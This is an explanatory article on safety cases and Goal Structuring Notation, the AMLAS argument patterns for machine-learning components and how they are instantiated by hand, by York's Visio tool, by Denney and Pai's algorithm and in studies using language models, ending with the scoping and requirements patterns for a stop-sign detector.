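# The safety argument patterns in AMLAS and how they are filled in

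## Safety cases, Goal Structuring Notation and reusable arguments

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method for arguing that a machine-learning component, such as the part of a self-driving car that recognises stop signs, is safe enough to use. Researchers at the University of York published it in 2021. It supplies six argument templates, which a developer fills in with claims and evidence about a specific component. Together, the six completed arguments make up a safety case for that component.

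Engineers wrote safety cases for railways and aircraft long before anyone wrote them for machine learning. Researchers at York began drawing the arguments as diagrams in the early 1990s, and the first templates for these diagrams followed later that decade.

### What a safety case is

*A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) defines a safety case as communicating a "clear, comprehensive and defensible argument" that a system is acceptably safe in a particular context. Kelly uses "acceptably" because nobody can achieve absolute safety. The context matters because almost any object is dangerous if someone misuses it (Kelly's example is a house brick).

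Regulators used to prescribe rules, such as construction codes, and operators claimed safety by following them. Later standards required designers and operators to present an argument for why their system was safe. Kelly attributes this change partly to disasters such as the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform and the Clapham rail crash, both in 1988. Safety standards already existed, and the designers and operators were not ignorant of safety, but they had failed to show that they had thought about it systematically and thoroughly.

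Kelly, who had reviewed a number of safety cases, describes a common failing in which hundreds of pages of fault trees (diagrams that trace a failure back to its possible causes) come with little explanation of how they bear on the safety objectives. The reader has to guess at the argument. Kelly points out that a company can have a document with "Safety Case" on the cover and still have no safety case. Writing the argument in prose does not reliably solve the problem. One passage that Kelly took from a real industrial safety case refers the reader to two other documents within two sentences, and it is hard to tell what its writer concluded.

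### Drawing the argument

York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) to address that problem. In GSN, each claim has its own box, with a line connecting it to whatever supports it. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British community interest company, publishes the definition as the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard*, now in its third version (2021). According to Kelly, the notation's uses by 2003 included Eurofighter avionics, Rolls-Royce Trent engine controls and London's Jubilee Line extension. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for frontier AI, cites evidence from 2014 that three quarters of all UK military aircraft had a GSN-based safety case.

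The notation has six kinds of element. Five boxes from Kelly's own example, the control system of an industrial press, are enough to show four of them:

| Element | Shape | Content in the press argument |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | Rectangle | The control system's logic is free of faults |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | Argue that every identified software hazard is absent |
| Context | Box with rounded ends | The identified software hazards |
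| Goal (a sub-goal of the first) | Rectangle | Past the point of no return, only a component failure can make the press close unintentionally |
| Solution | Circle | Results of tests directed at the hazards |

The top goal is the claim that the author wants the reader to accept. No single test could establish it, so the strategy is to break it up by taking the known software hazards one at a time and showing that the system is free of each. The sub-goal deals with one of those hazards and is narrow enough for evidence to support directly. The solution refers to that evidence.

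Two kinds of line join the boxes. A line with a solid arrowhead means "supported by" and runs downwards from a claim to its support: from the goal to the strategy, from the strategy to the sub-goal, and from the sub-goal to the solution. A line with a hollow arrowhead means "in context of". Here it links the strategy to the hazards, so the reader knows what "every identified hazard" covers. SCSC forbids loops, so no goal can support itself indirectly.

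SCSC also has rules about wording. A goal must be a proposition, something that could be true or false. A solution must be a noun phrase, such as "test results", because it only refers to an item of evidence and makes no claim. The claim that the evidence supports could be false, so a reviewer needs to see it written out.

The other two elements are ovals, marked A for assumption and J for justification. An assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported. SCSC's example, attached to a strategy much like the one above, is that the engineers have identified all credible hazards. The press argument depends heavily on a similar assumption, because if the engineers overlooked a hazard, every sub-goal could be true and the top goal still false. A justification gives the author's reason for a claim or an approach, such as that an industry standard permits it. Contexts and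 assumptions apply to everything beneath the element they are attached to, whereas a justification applies only to that element.

Kelly's full diagram also has a second strategy (argue that the system satisfies all its safety requirements), five sub-goals in all, and a fault tree as further evidence under the sub-goal about the press closing. Even a large diagram of this kind only records what its author asserts. An author who draws two sub-goals under a goal is asserting that the two are sufficient, and SCSC is explicit that using the notation does not make this true. The diagram does let a reviewer identify the particular line or box that seems doubtful.

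### From one argument to a pattern

The press argument concerns one machine, but its structure (list the hazards, then deal with each) would suit many others. Engineers had noticed this and were already reusing old arguments, mostly by copying text from one project's safety case into the next. *Safety Case Construction and Reuse Using Patterns* (Kelly and McDermid, 1997) proposed patterns as a more orderly method, and their 1998 follow-up, *Safety Case Patterns*, described the problems with copying. The new system's context might differ from the old one's, so that an assumption the argument depended on no longer held. Nobody tracked where an argument had been reused, so a faulty one could spread from project to project. Teams also missed good arguments they could have reused, managers could not plan around reuse that happened by chance, and no one wrote down what experienced safety engineers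 knew.

A pattern is an argument structure that leaves the details of the particular system blank. Kelly and McDermid borrowed the idea from software design patterns, which came from the architect Christopher Alexander's catalogues of what makes buildings work. Their simplest example is an argument that a system is safe because each of its functions is safe. Its top goal is "{System X} is Safe", where the curly brackets mark a placeholder that the pattern's user must replace with the name of the actual system.

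Suppose the system is a train's door controller with three safety-related functions: it keeps the doors shut while the train is moving, reopens them if they meet an obstruction, and releases them in an emergency. Below the strategy, the pattern has a single goal, "{Function Y} is safe". The link to this goal has a solid ball labelled *n*, which means that the engineer repeats the branch once for each of the *n* functions listed in the context. In this example, the engineer writes three goals.

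The pattern also contains a choice, which GSN now draws as a solid diamond on the link. The engineer must claim either that the functions are independent or that any interactions between them are harmless. The door controller's functions are not independent, because one holds the doors shut and another releases them. The engineer therefore has to claim that their interactions are harmless and find support for that claim.

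SCSC has since specified these symbols in more detail. A ball with no label means one or more copies, a hollow ball marks an optional branch, and a label such as "1 of 3" beside the diamond shows how many of the alternatives the user must argue.

Two further marks show what work remains on a box. A small triangle beneath it means that it is uninstantiated, so it still contains a placeholder. A hollow diamond means that it is undeveloped, so nobody has yet supplied its support. A box can carry both. Once the engineer has written "The obstruction function is safe", the triangle goes because the goal now names a real function, but the diamond stays because the claim still has no support. An engineer can therefore fill in a whole template without having done much to support its claims.

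Some choices depend on the facts of the system. Kelly and McDermid's fully documented example concerns the principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing each risk until the cost of reducing it further would be out of all proportion to the benefit. One goal in the example is that the system contains no intolerable risks. If the project found none, the engineer cites the hazard log. If it found some, the engineer must argue for each hazard that the team has eliminated it or reduced its risk to an acceptable level.

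These symbols do not prevent misuse, because any system's name can be put in place of {System X}, including the name of a system for which the argument is wrong. Kelly and McDermid therefore insisted that a safety case pattern include a written description as well as a diagram. The description covers the pattern's intent, the circumstances in which it applies and, more importantly for safety, those in which it does not. Their description of the ALARP pattern restricts it to settings that accept the ALARP principle, lists the goals that will still need support after the pattern is applied, and warns of pitfalls, such as defining "intolerable", "tolerable" and "negligible" so that some hazards fall into none of the three. SCSC now expects a similar description with every pattern.

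The reasons for using patterns have changed little since then. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues write in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (2025) that reusing arguments saves effort and spreads good practice, but can be dangerous when done inappropriately. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) gives much the same reasons for the many pattern studies it surveys.

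### AMLAS and its six stages

York's earlier patterns covered conventional software. Hawkins and Kelly's *A Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue* offered a set that engineers could combine into a single argument about a program's safety. These patterns do not fit machine learning well, because a conventional program starts from a detailed specification, while the developers of a machine-learning model largely replace the specification with examples and use an algorithm to derive the behaviour from them. Much of what could go wrong therefore comes from the choice of data and the training, and a safety argument has to address both.

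AMLAS is York's attempt at such an argument. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) wrote *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* for York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme, now the Centre for Assuring Autonomy (Preston, Sujan and Habli). AMLAS divides the work into six stages, each with its own pattern. The letters in the last column of the table below come from Paterson and colleagues (2025).

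| Stage | What the developer has to show | Pattern and finished argument |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Safety assurance scoping | Which safety requirements fall to the component, and in what system and environment it must meet them | [F], [G] |
| 2. Requirements assurance | That measurable requirements on the model preserve the intent of the requirements on the component | [I], [K] |
| 3. Data management | That the data for training, testing and verification is good enough | [R], [T] |
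| 4. Model learning | That the team developed the model soundly and that it meets its requirements on the team's own test data | [W], [Y] |
| 5. Model verification | That the model also meets them on data that played no part in its development | [BB], [CC] |
| 6. Model deployment | That the component still meets its safety requirements once it is part of the real system | [II], [JJ] |

The stages run alongside development, and their order is not strict. If verification reveals conditions in which the model fails, the team may have to collect more data, retrain the model or even rewrite the requirements.

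AMLAS covers a single machine-learning component, which it defines as a trained model together with the hardware and software that run it. Somebody else must already have identified what could go wrong with the whole car or aircraft and worked out the resulting safety requirements. AMLAS takes those requirements as an input and explicitly assumes they are correct. A sound AMLAS argument based on a poor hazard analysis would therefore prove very little about the vehicle.

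The guidance also has a technical limit, as it is mainly for offline supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples before release and the model does not keep learning in use. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that other kinds of machine learning, such as reinforcement learning (training by reward), may also benefit, particularly from the guidance on requirements and data. Paterson and colleagues add that they are concerned with traditional components, such as image classifiers, and not with large language models.

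The letters in the table are the labels AMLAS gives to every artefact, meaning every document, data set, model or result that an activity uses or produces. In Stage 1, for example, [A] is the system's safety requirements, [B] describes the operating environment, [C] the system and [D] the component. From these the team derives [E], the safety requirements allocated to the component. It then fills in the blank pattern [F] with references to [B], [C], [D] and [E] to produce [G], the finished scoping argument. Every stage ends with an activity that turns a blank pattern into an argument in this way.

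Labelling each artefact with a letter makes dependencies easy to follow. Stage 2 produces the safety requirements on the model, [H], and the next three stages all use them, so a team that changes [H] can find the arguments that may no longer hold. In the 2025 patterns, most context and solution boxes show the letter of the artefact that belongs in them. The 2025 diagram of the model learning stage mislabels the allocated safety requirements as [N], which normally means the development data. They are labelled [E] everywhere else.

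### Versions

The patterns are slightly older than AMLAS. In 2019 Picardi and several York colleagues published a first attempt, built around models that help doctors diagnose retinal diseases. *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, by Picardi, Paterson and colleagues, revised it in 2020. The revised version had one main pattern with a single claim, that the model satisfies its safety requirements in its operating context, supported directly only by the verification results. Most of the difficult questions were about whether the requirements, the data and the model deserved confidence. These were handled in side arguments, attached to the main one at what GSN calls assurance claim points. Each side argument followed the same generic pattern of listing the properties that the item should have, then showing which activities secured them.

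Picardi and colleagues also recognised that patterns were not enough, because a template sets out what kind of claim to make about training data, but not what to do to the data to make the claim true, or what records to keep. They therefore added a five-stage development process, whose outputs would serve as the evidence. Version 1 of AMLAS added an initial scoping stage and a separate pattern for each stage. Paterson and colleagues think AMLAS differs from earlier work because it links the development work to the safety argument. They say that three earlier sets of templates for machine-learning safety cases give no guidance on how to connect the proposed structure to what developers do.

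Version 1 of AMLAS appeared in February 2021; the University of York's *AAIP launches new guidance to assure the safety of machine learned components* (2021) is dated 4 February. Version 1 has 17 activities and 34 lettered artefacts, from [A] to [HH], while the 2025 journal version has 18 activities and 36 artefacts, from [A] to [JJ]. The added activity and artefacts are all in the deployment stage, and they changed the letters of some existing artefacts. The finished deployment argument, for example, is [HH] in version 1 but [JJ] in the journal version, where [HH] is the results of integration testing. Comparing two published safety cases therefore requires checking which lettering each one follows.

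York's website does not make clear which version of the AMLAS guidance it now distributes. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Download AMLAS* page offers one PDF of the guidance and gives no version number. The centre's main page on the method, *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, gives a version number only for a prototype Microsoft Visio tool and its user guide (version 1, May 2022). It also dates the launch of AMLAS to 2022, a year later than the actual launch. A copy of the guidance by Hawkins and colleagues elsewhere on York's site has "Version 1, February 2021" on its title page. Neither of the centre's pages mentions the revised patterns of 2025, so a team that starts from York's website could easily miss them.

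## Turning a pattern into a concrete argument, by hand and by software

Turning a pattern into an argument about a specific component is usually called instantiation, and it takes the same kind of work whichever version of the patterns a team uses. Part of the work is clerical, such as attaching the right document to each box, and software has handled much of that for years. The rest is reasoning about the component, and researchers have only recently begun to test whether language models can do it.

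### Filling in a pattern by hand

Take a team whose stop-sign detector has three safety requirements. Two concern performance: how many signs the detector must find, and from how far away. The third concerns robustness, meaning that the detector must keep this up when its input varies, for example in heavy rain. To instantiate a pattern, the team works through six steps:

1. Replace the placeholders. The team writes in the details of its own component, so that "{ML component}" becomes "the stop-sign detector, release 4".
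2. Link the artefacts. Most contexts and solutions stand for a document, a data set or a set of results, and the team attaches the right one to each.
3. Write the assumptions and justifications. Here the team records what it is taking for granted and why it chose the approach it did.
4. Expand the repeated branches. A branch that applies to every requirement needs three copies in this case.
5. Settle the choices. The verification pattern, for example, lets the team support a requirement with tests, with formal verification (a mathematical proof that the model has some property) or with both.
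6. Deal with whatever still lacks support. The team either develops the goal further, down to evidence, or leaves the hollow diamond on it so that a reviewer can see the gap.

The order is flexible, but it can affect the result. If the team copies a branch before making the choice inside it, the team can choose separately for each requirement, perhaps using a proof for one and tests for the other two. If the team makes the choice first, all three copies will contain the same choice.

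Linking an artefact takes little thought once the artefact exists. The scoping pattern needs a description of the operating environment, [B], which the team has already written and only has to attach. A justification usually has no existing file to attach. If the team requires the detector to find signs from at least 50 metres away, someone has to work out and explain why 50 metres is enough. The explanation might be that the car needs about 30 metres to stop at the speed limit and the other 20 allow for a late detection. A reviewer may disagree with that reasoning.

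In the AMLAS patterns, most boxes that cite evidence need only a link to an artefact. The University of York's *AMLAS Tool V1 User guide* (2022) lists the exceptions, whose text the user has to edit directly: every justification and assumption, some goals, and one context (C5.2, in the verification pattern).

The linked documents contain original reasoning too. *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo* (Odu, Belle and Wang, 2025) presents an AMLAS-based safety case for the part of Apollo, an open-source self-driving system, that predicts where nearby vehicles and pedestrians will go. Its description of the operating environment includes the assumption that all obstacles act independently, which is doubtful because drivers brake for pedestrians and for each other. Linking that description to a context box brings the assumption into the argument, and a reviewer who looks only at the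 diagram could easily miss it.

### The AMLAS Tool

AAIP (2022), the York programme behind AMLAS, released a free tool for this work in May 2022. It is an add-in for Microsoft Visio, a drawing program, and comes with a template document. The template has pages for each stage's activities and argument, and a page that shows all the stages' arguments together. The tool follows version 1.1 of the guidance, so it does not include York's 2025 changes to the patterns.

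A team enters each artefact only once. When the team adds the requirements on the model, [H], the tool updates every box that refers to them. This makes it harder for a team to cite one version of its requirements in the verification argument and another in the argument about data. Double-clicking one of these boxes takes the user back to the artefact it refers to.

Each artefact starts with its letter and a description in curly brackets, such as {System Safety Requirements} for [A]. The tool counts the artefact as instantiated once the user attaches a file reference or changes the description. It then removes the curly brackets, gives the artefact a dark green border, and removes the small triangle from every box that refers to it. The same rule applies to the justifications, assumptions and other text that the user edits directly. Changing one word of the placeholder would therefore be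 enough for it to count as instantiated. The guide describes no check on what a linked file contains.

The tool also shows the team's progress, with a green bar for each stage, a purple bar giving a percentage for the whole process, and a count of the instantiated artefacts. As far as the guide explains them, these figures track how many slots the team has filled, regardless of what the slots contain.

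Repeated branches begin in the Stage 2 pattern, where the user clicks on a filled circle and enters the number of performance and robustness requirements. The tool then redraws the verification argument to match. The University of York's example has two performance requirements and three robustness requirements, so the verification evidence form has five tabs, one for each requirement, with room for files, descriptions and notes.

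To choose between testing and formal verification, the user clicks the solid diamond and removes the branch the team is not using. At least one branch must stay, but the user can keep both, since a team may want to test a requirement and also prove something about it.

Users can change very little else. Most of the text is locked, and York warns that tampering with the underlying shapes could damage the document beyond repair. These restrictions are meant to keep the data consistent across the stages, but they also prevent a team from adding a goal for a concern about its component that the pattern does not cover. York said that a later version might let users build their own argument structures, and it planned to improve exports to Word and Excel.

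The tool draws the diagram and keeps its references consistent, but the team still has to produce the evidence and write the reasoning. AAIP therefore overstated what the tool does when it advertised it as a way to "automatically create the safety case". *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes tool support for automating AMLAS activities as limited, particularly for evidence management and safety case generation.

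### Instantiation as an algorithm

The AMLAS Tool works only with the AMLAS patterns. Software that can fill in any pattern needs a precise definition of a pattern. Denney and Pai (2015) supplied one, with an accompanying algorithm, in *Safety Case Patterns: Theory and Applications*, at a time when the GSN standard explained patterns only informally. They were building a toolset called AdvoCATE at NASA's Ames Research Center, and their motive was practical. *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development*, also by Denney and Pai, explains that existing tools left engineers to instantiate patterns by hand, for example by copying and pasting.

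They define a pattern as a graph with six parts, written ⟨N, l, p, m, c, →⟩:

| Symbol | What it records |
| --- | --- |
| N | The boxes |
| l | Each box's kind (goal, strategy and so on), text, status and any extra data about it |
| p | The parameter (placeholder) in a box, if it has one, and the type of value that may replace it |
| m | The lowest and highest number of times that a branch may repeat |
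| c | The lowest and highest number of alternatives that the user may pick at a choice |
| → | The links between boxes |

Boxes with a parameter are called "data nodes", and the others are called "boilerplate" because their wording stays the same in every argument. Since each parameter has a type, software can reject a value of the wrong type, such as a hazard where the pattern needs a requirement, but it cannot check whether a value of the right type is correct.

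The software turns a pattern into an argument using four operations: replacing a parameter with a value, choosing among alternatives, copying a repeated branch, and unrolling a loop. Loops are useful when a requirement breaks down into smaller requirements, which may break down again in the same way. Denney and Pai define the meaning of a pattern as the set of all finished arguments these operations can produce. They also note that the order of the operations matters, because making a choice inside a loop before unrolling the loop can produce a different argument from making that choice afterwards.

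Three further conditions exclude patterns that look reasonable but would not work. Every loop must have a way out, or the argument would never reach any evidence. No box in the finished argument may have two parents. Every repeated branch must contain data that distinguishes its copies, because repeating "The tests are adequate" three times would be pointless if nothing showed which tests each copy was about.

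The values themselves go in a table, with a column for each data node. Denney and Pai illustrate this with a pattern of three goals, one below the other, in which the second and third can repeat. Their example uses single letters as values. Here is a table of the same shape for a train's door controller:

| G1: The {system} is safe | G2: The {function} is safe | G3: The requirement for {behaviour} is met |
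| --- | --- | --- |
| door controller | [obstruction function, emergency release] | ([reopening on a hand, reopening on a bag], [release without power, release from inside, release from outside]) |

From this single row, the algorithm produces eight goals:

- The door controller is safe
  - The obstruction function is safe
    - The requirement for reopening on a hand is met
    - The requirement for reopening on a bag is met
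  - The emergency release is safe
    - The requirement for release without power is met
    - The requirement for release from inside is met
    - The requirement for release from outside is met

The algorithm reads the table one row at a time, from left to right. For each value it creates a new box, writes the value in place of the parameter and attaches the box to its parent. If the pattern has boilerplate between the parent and the new box, it copies that too. It uses the brackets in the last column to choose the parent, so the two requirements in the first group go under the obstruction function and the three in the second group go under the emergency release.

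Larger arguments need more rows. Each later row starts with a "join", which identifies an existing box and the value in it, and the algorithm attaches the new branch there. To add the function that keeps the doors shut while the train is moving, an engineer would write a row that joins at G1 with the value "door controller". Denney and Pai used such tables with a pattern for breaking down requirements, drawn from their work on the safety case for an unmanned aircraft. In their sample table, requirement R1 splits into R1.1 and R1.2, and R1.2 splits again into R1.2.1 and R1.2.2. Other columns hold the verification methods and the evidence.

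They also state a correctness theorem and sketch its proof. If the pattern meets the three conditions and the table fits the pattern, the algorithm's output is part of an argument that the pattern allows. If the table is also complete, the output is a complete argument of that kind. The theorem covers only the argument's structure, so it would hold even if the emergency release did not work and every claim about it were false.

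Denney and Pai argue that this frees engineers and regulators from checking whether someone copied the pattern properly, so they can focus on whether it was the right pattern, whether its reasoning has gaps, and what evidence the claims need. Reviewing one small pattern for fallacies is also easier than reviewing the much larger argument generated from it. That seems right for flaws in the pattern itself, but reviewing the pattern will not reveal a false value in the table.

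By design, Denney and Pai's algorithm leaves out any data node for which the table has no value. If an engineer forgot the three requirements on the emergency release, the output would have no boxes for them, and a reviewer who did not know the pattern might not realise that anything was missing. The AMLAS Tool is safer in this respect because it keeps the empty box in the diagram with a triangle beneath it. Denney and Pai mention that their algorithm could similarly keep such boxes and mark them as uninstantiated, but they left this for future work.

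Denney and Pai also left open how to produce the tables automatically from a project's own records. Even with that solved, instantiating patterns would be only one part of building an argument. Engineers also have to define claims, write the justifications that go in the tables, select evidence, and find and fix weaknesses. Sometimes they also have to write what Denney and Pai call "glue arguments" to connect one instantiated pattern to another.

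### Experiments with language models

A language model can write a plausible justification in seconds, so it is an obvious candidate for filling the slots that the earlier tools leave to people. In October 2024, Odu, Belle, Wang and other researchers proposed giving a model a pattern and information about a system, and having it write the finished argument. They later built the method into a tool called SmartGSN. The 2025 study of Baidu Apollo applied the same method to AMLAS patterns.

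Odu and colleagues first made a safety case by hand to compare with the model's output. They followed an adaptation of AMLAS for systems already in operation, and used the patterns from three of the six stages: scoping, safety requirements and deployment. They took their information from Apollo's public code and from published papers. They listed five functions of the trajectory prediction component and asked what would happen if it performed each one wrongly. This led to four safety goals, such as preventing collisions at intersections. The finished case had 38 GSN elements, including 15 goals, 6 strategies and 5 solutions.

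They then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, create the same safety case under two conditions, with five runs of each. In one condition the model received:

- the combined AMLAS pattern, rewritten as text in a formal style
- the rules for reading that text, and an explanation of GSN
- information about Apollo, including artefacts from the handmade case
- one worked example, a pattern and the resulting argument for a different machine-learning system

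In the other condition, the model got only a brief request to create a safety case for Apollo's trajectory prediction component. It did not even receive the pattern. The researchers scored each result by its similarity to their own case:

| Mean score over five runs | With the pattern and background | With only the brief request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact match | 0.386 | 0.014 |
| BLEU | 0.47 | 0.01 |
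| Semantic similarity | 0.82 | 0.212 |

Exact match counts only word-for-word agreement. BLEU, a measure developed for machine translation, counts shared sequences of words. Semantic similarity compares numerical representations of the two texts, so a paraphrase can still score well.

The large gap between the columns is not very informative. The better-equipped model had the pattern that the human authors used and artefacts that they had written, so a closer match to their text was to be expected. Some of the agreement must come from boilerplate that both texts took from the pattern. The results also do not show which part of the background material helped, because the researchers supplied either all of it or none.

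A more basic problem is that similarity to a reference case measures quality only if the reference is good. Two of the paper's authors reviewed the handmade reference case against nine criteria, such as clarity and correct use of GSN, and gave it an average of 1.28 on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The engineers who developed Apollo have not reviewed it. The case requires the average error in an obstacle's predicted position to stay within 0.001 metres, or one millimetre, which is unrealistic for a pedestrian who may change direction at any moment. A model that replaced this with a realistic figure would have lost marks.

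For the same reason, the experiment could not show whether a language model can outperform human experts at this task, which was one of Odu and colleagues' research questions. The experts' own text defined a perfect score, so the model could at best match them.

They do not list the errors GPT-4o made. They report that a model may give inaccurate or inconsistent output when it lacks relevant information, and they leave a manual assessment of the generated cases for future work. The exact match score of 0.386 shows that much of the wording differed from the reference, but some of the differences could be harmless or even improvements. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and much stronger models have since replaced it, so the scores are a poor guide to what a current model could do.

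The three patterns that Odu and colleagues left out cover data management, model learning and verification. Much of the evidence specific to machine learning belongs in these patterns, so the experiment did not test how well a model would handle it. They conclude that people should do the hazard analysis and gather the artefacts, while the model drafts the argument. They also suggest that AMLAS add an explicit phase for reviewing the finished safety case.

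Graydon and Lehman, of NASA's Langley Research Center, are much more sceptical about the whole field in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025). They surveyed 14 papers, theses and preprints, 7 of which proposed using language models to generate arguments or parts of them. Only 8 of the 14 described any study of whether the idea works. Some of these studies asked a model questions about GSN, such as how many kinds of element it has, although the answers are in manuals available online. Six tested whether a model could reproduce something people had already written.

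Graydon and Lehman object that the published examples in these replication studies were older than the models, so a model might have been repeating its training data. The examples were also small and came from academic papers, with little of the detail that real certification requires. Graydon and Lehman conclude that there is no evidence that models can produce full safety arguments in any field.

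Their point about training data applies less to the Apollo experiment, because the researchers wrote the reference case themselves, but their complaint about small academic examples still applies. The case has 38 elements and covers half of the AMLAS stages, far less than a regulator would expect for a self-driving car.

They also doubt that a model would save much work, because they think the hard part of a safety argument is the thinking, not the typing. A model may even make the thinking harder, because the engineer has to supervise a draft instead of writing one, and nobody has established how well people do that. Part of the difficulty is that a wrong answer can look well organised. One of their examples is a Google AI summary about safety cases for "PES", which they took to mean programmable electronic systems. The summary gave a tidy list of the parts of a safety case, but it treated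 "PES" as personal protective equipment and went on to discuss masks, gloves and full body suits.

Graydon and Lehman suggest comparing language models with other kinds of help as well as with unaided people. If a model helps because it has absorbed common patterns of argument, giving engineers the patterns might be just as effective. AMLAS already provides such patterns, so a fair experiment would compare engineers who have them and a language model with engineers who have only the patterns. The Apollo study did not include this comparison.

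Later work has tried to tie the generated text more closely to a company's documents. In *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026) argue that most earlier methods relied on what the model had learned in training, and so produced arguments that were valid in form but unsound in content. Their agent, which uses Qwen3-Coder-30B, searches a company's files, refines its searches based on what it finds, and then writes an argument that cites the results. It runs on the company's own computers, so the company doesn't have to send confidential design documents to an outside service.

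In a trial, the agent wrote 70 assurance cases for a wildfire monitoring system that has to comply with the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act. The cases covered seven of the Act's requirements. "Assurance case" is the broader term for safety cases and similar arguments about other properties, such as security. The agent used a simpler format of claims, arguments and evidence, without AMLAS patterns or GSN.

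Of the 356 items of evidence in these cases, 307 (86.2%) cited a document or other artefact. Ikhwantri and colleagues treat the other 49 as signs of where the company's documentation may have gaps. They note that the percentage measures whether evidence is traceable, not whether it is correct. The AMLAS Tool's test for an artefact has the same limit, since a file reference is enough to pass it.

The researchers also trained a second, smaller model to check whether a piece of evidence supports the claim above it. This check matters more than counting citations, because a real document can be irrelevant to the claim that cites it. The second model was right 88% of the time on records from an independent auditor. The test set covered only three requirements and had at most 30 pairs of statements, so a few different answers would have changed that figure noticeably. The researchers also highlighted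 the words that most influenced the model and asked the manager responsible for the product to rate how well they explained its outputs. The ratings averaged 3.06 out of 5.

Generated arguments can differ from human ones in structure as well as wording. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026) compares a case written by a language model with a human-written one and finds that the model connected its boxes in a different hierarchy and used a different mix of box types. A pattern should limit this variation, since it fixes most of the links in advance. An engineer could also let an algorithm like Denney and Pai's build the structure and use the model only to write the text of the justifications and assumptions. Reviewers would then know which sentences a model had written and could concentrate on those.

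## The scoping and safety requirements patterns

The first two AMLAS patterns form the top of the finished safety case. The Stage 1 pattern contains the overall claim about the component and identifies the system and environment that the claim covers. The Stage 2 pattern connects the claim to requirements that engineers can measure on a model. Paterson and colleagues illustrate both with a detector that finds stop signs in images from a car's camera. Their measurable requirements are too weak, because a detector can meet them and still violate the safety requirements they were derived from. A team should catch this kind of mistake at goal G2.3 of the Stage 2 pattern.

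### The scoping pattern

The Stage 1 pattern has seven boxes:

| Box | Content in the pattern | For the stop-sign detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| G1.1 | {ML component} satisfies its allocated system safety requirements in the defined environment | The object detection component satisfies them |
| C1.1 [B] | The operating environment | UK roads, with the expected range of weather and light |
| C1.2 [C] | The system and its architecture | A report on the car's camera, detector, decision component and brakes |
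| C1.3 [D] | The ML component | It takes one video frame at a time and returns a box and a label for each object it finds |
| C1.4 [E] | The safety requirements allocated to the component | SR1, SR2 and SR3 (below) |
| A1.1 | The system safety process has identified those requirements | The same |
| S1.1 | Argue over the component's development and deployment | The same |

G1.1 covers only the requirements in C1.4, and only in the system and environment that the other contexts describe, so it is narrower than a claim that the detector is safe. Hawkins and colleagues mention models that predict deaths among intensive-care patients with COVID-19. These predictions are highly sensitive to a hospital's admission criteria, so moving such a model to another hospital could invalidate its safety argument even if nobody changed the model.

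The system description can also affect how strict the requirement needs to be. If the car carries a map of stop signs, the team may be able to set a looser requirement for the detector, because the map would show some of the signs it misses. A human supervisor could have the same effect, but people often trust automated systems too much, and Hawkins and colleagues want the team to take that into account.

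Strategy S1.1 divides the argument into a development branch, which continues in the Stage 2 pattern, and a deployment branch, which continues in the Stage 6 pattern. G1.1 needs both branches because a model that works well on the developers' computers may work less well on the car's.

### What A1.1 hands over

AMLAS assumes that the allocated requirements are correct, and the argument records this assumption as A1.1. AMLAS leaves it to the system safety process to find the hazards, decide how much risk is acceptable, and establish how the component's failures could contribute to each hazard.

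The team that uses AMLAS does some of this work itself in Activity 1, when it derives the component's requirements, [E], from the system's safety requirements, [A]. But [A] does not appear in any box of the pattern, so the argument does not show that [E] follows from [A] and relies on A1.1 for the whole step.

Hawkins and colleagues want the safety case for the overall system to include a full argument for A1.1, with evidence. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS and keeps the same division of labour.

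York has a separate method for the wider system, which Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) set out in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) describes SACE's eight stages. In the fourth stage, engineers break the system's safety requirements down into requirements for its components. They must record which requirement each new one came from and explain why it preserves the original's intent.

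The contexts may also need support. Paterson and colleagues suggest arguing separately that each description is good enough, but they omit these arguments from the diagram to keep it clear. A team that works only from the diagram could easily forget them.

### The detector's safety requirements

Paterson and colleagues start from the number of stop signs the car could acceptably miss in 1,000 miles, which might be set by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. They combine this with the number of signs the car is likely to meet over that distance to get an acceptable probability of missing any one sign. The camera captures each sign in many frames, so the frame rate and the decision component's rules determine how many frames need a correct detection. The car's top speed and worst-case braking determine how far away it must detect the sign.

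This analysis leads to the first of three safety requirements. The other two concern false detections and location:

- **SR1:** The detector correctly detects any stop sign on the car's planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames where there is a stop sign within 80 metres.
- **SR2:** The probability that the detector reports a stop sign on the planned route where there is none is less than 1% in each frame.
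- **SR3:** The detector places stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

SR2 exists because a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind, or may prompt another driver to overtake suddenly. SR3 prevents the car from obeying a sign meant for other traffic, such as a sign at a motorway exit when the car is staying on the motorway.

Paterson and colleagues describe the reasoning behind the numbers but do not give the speeds, frame rates or accident data needed to derive them, so they are best treated as illustrative. Whether the numbers are strict enough depends on the rest of the car. With a camera that takes 30 frames per second, for example, a 1% error rate means about 18 false detections a minute. That could be acceptable if the decision component ignores isolated detections, but not if it brakes for each one.

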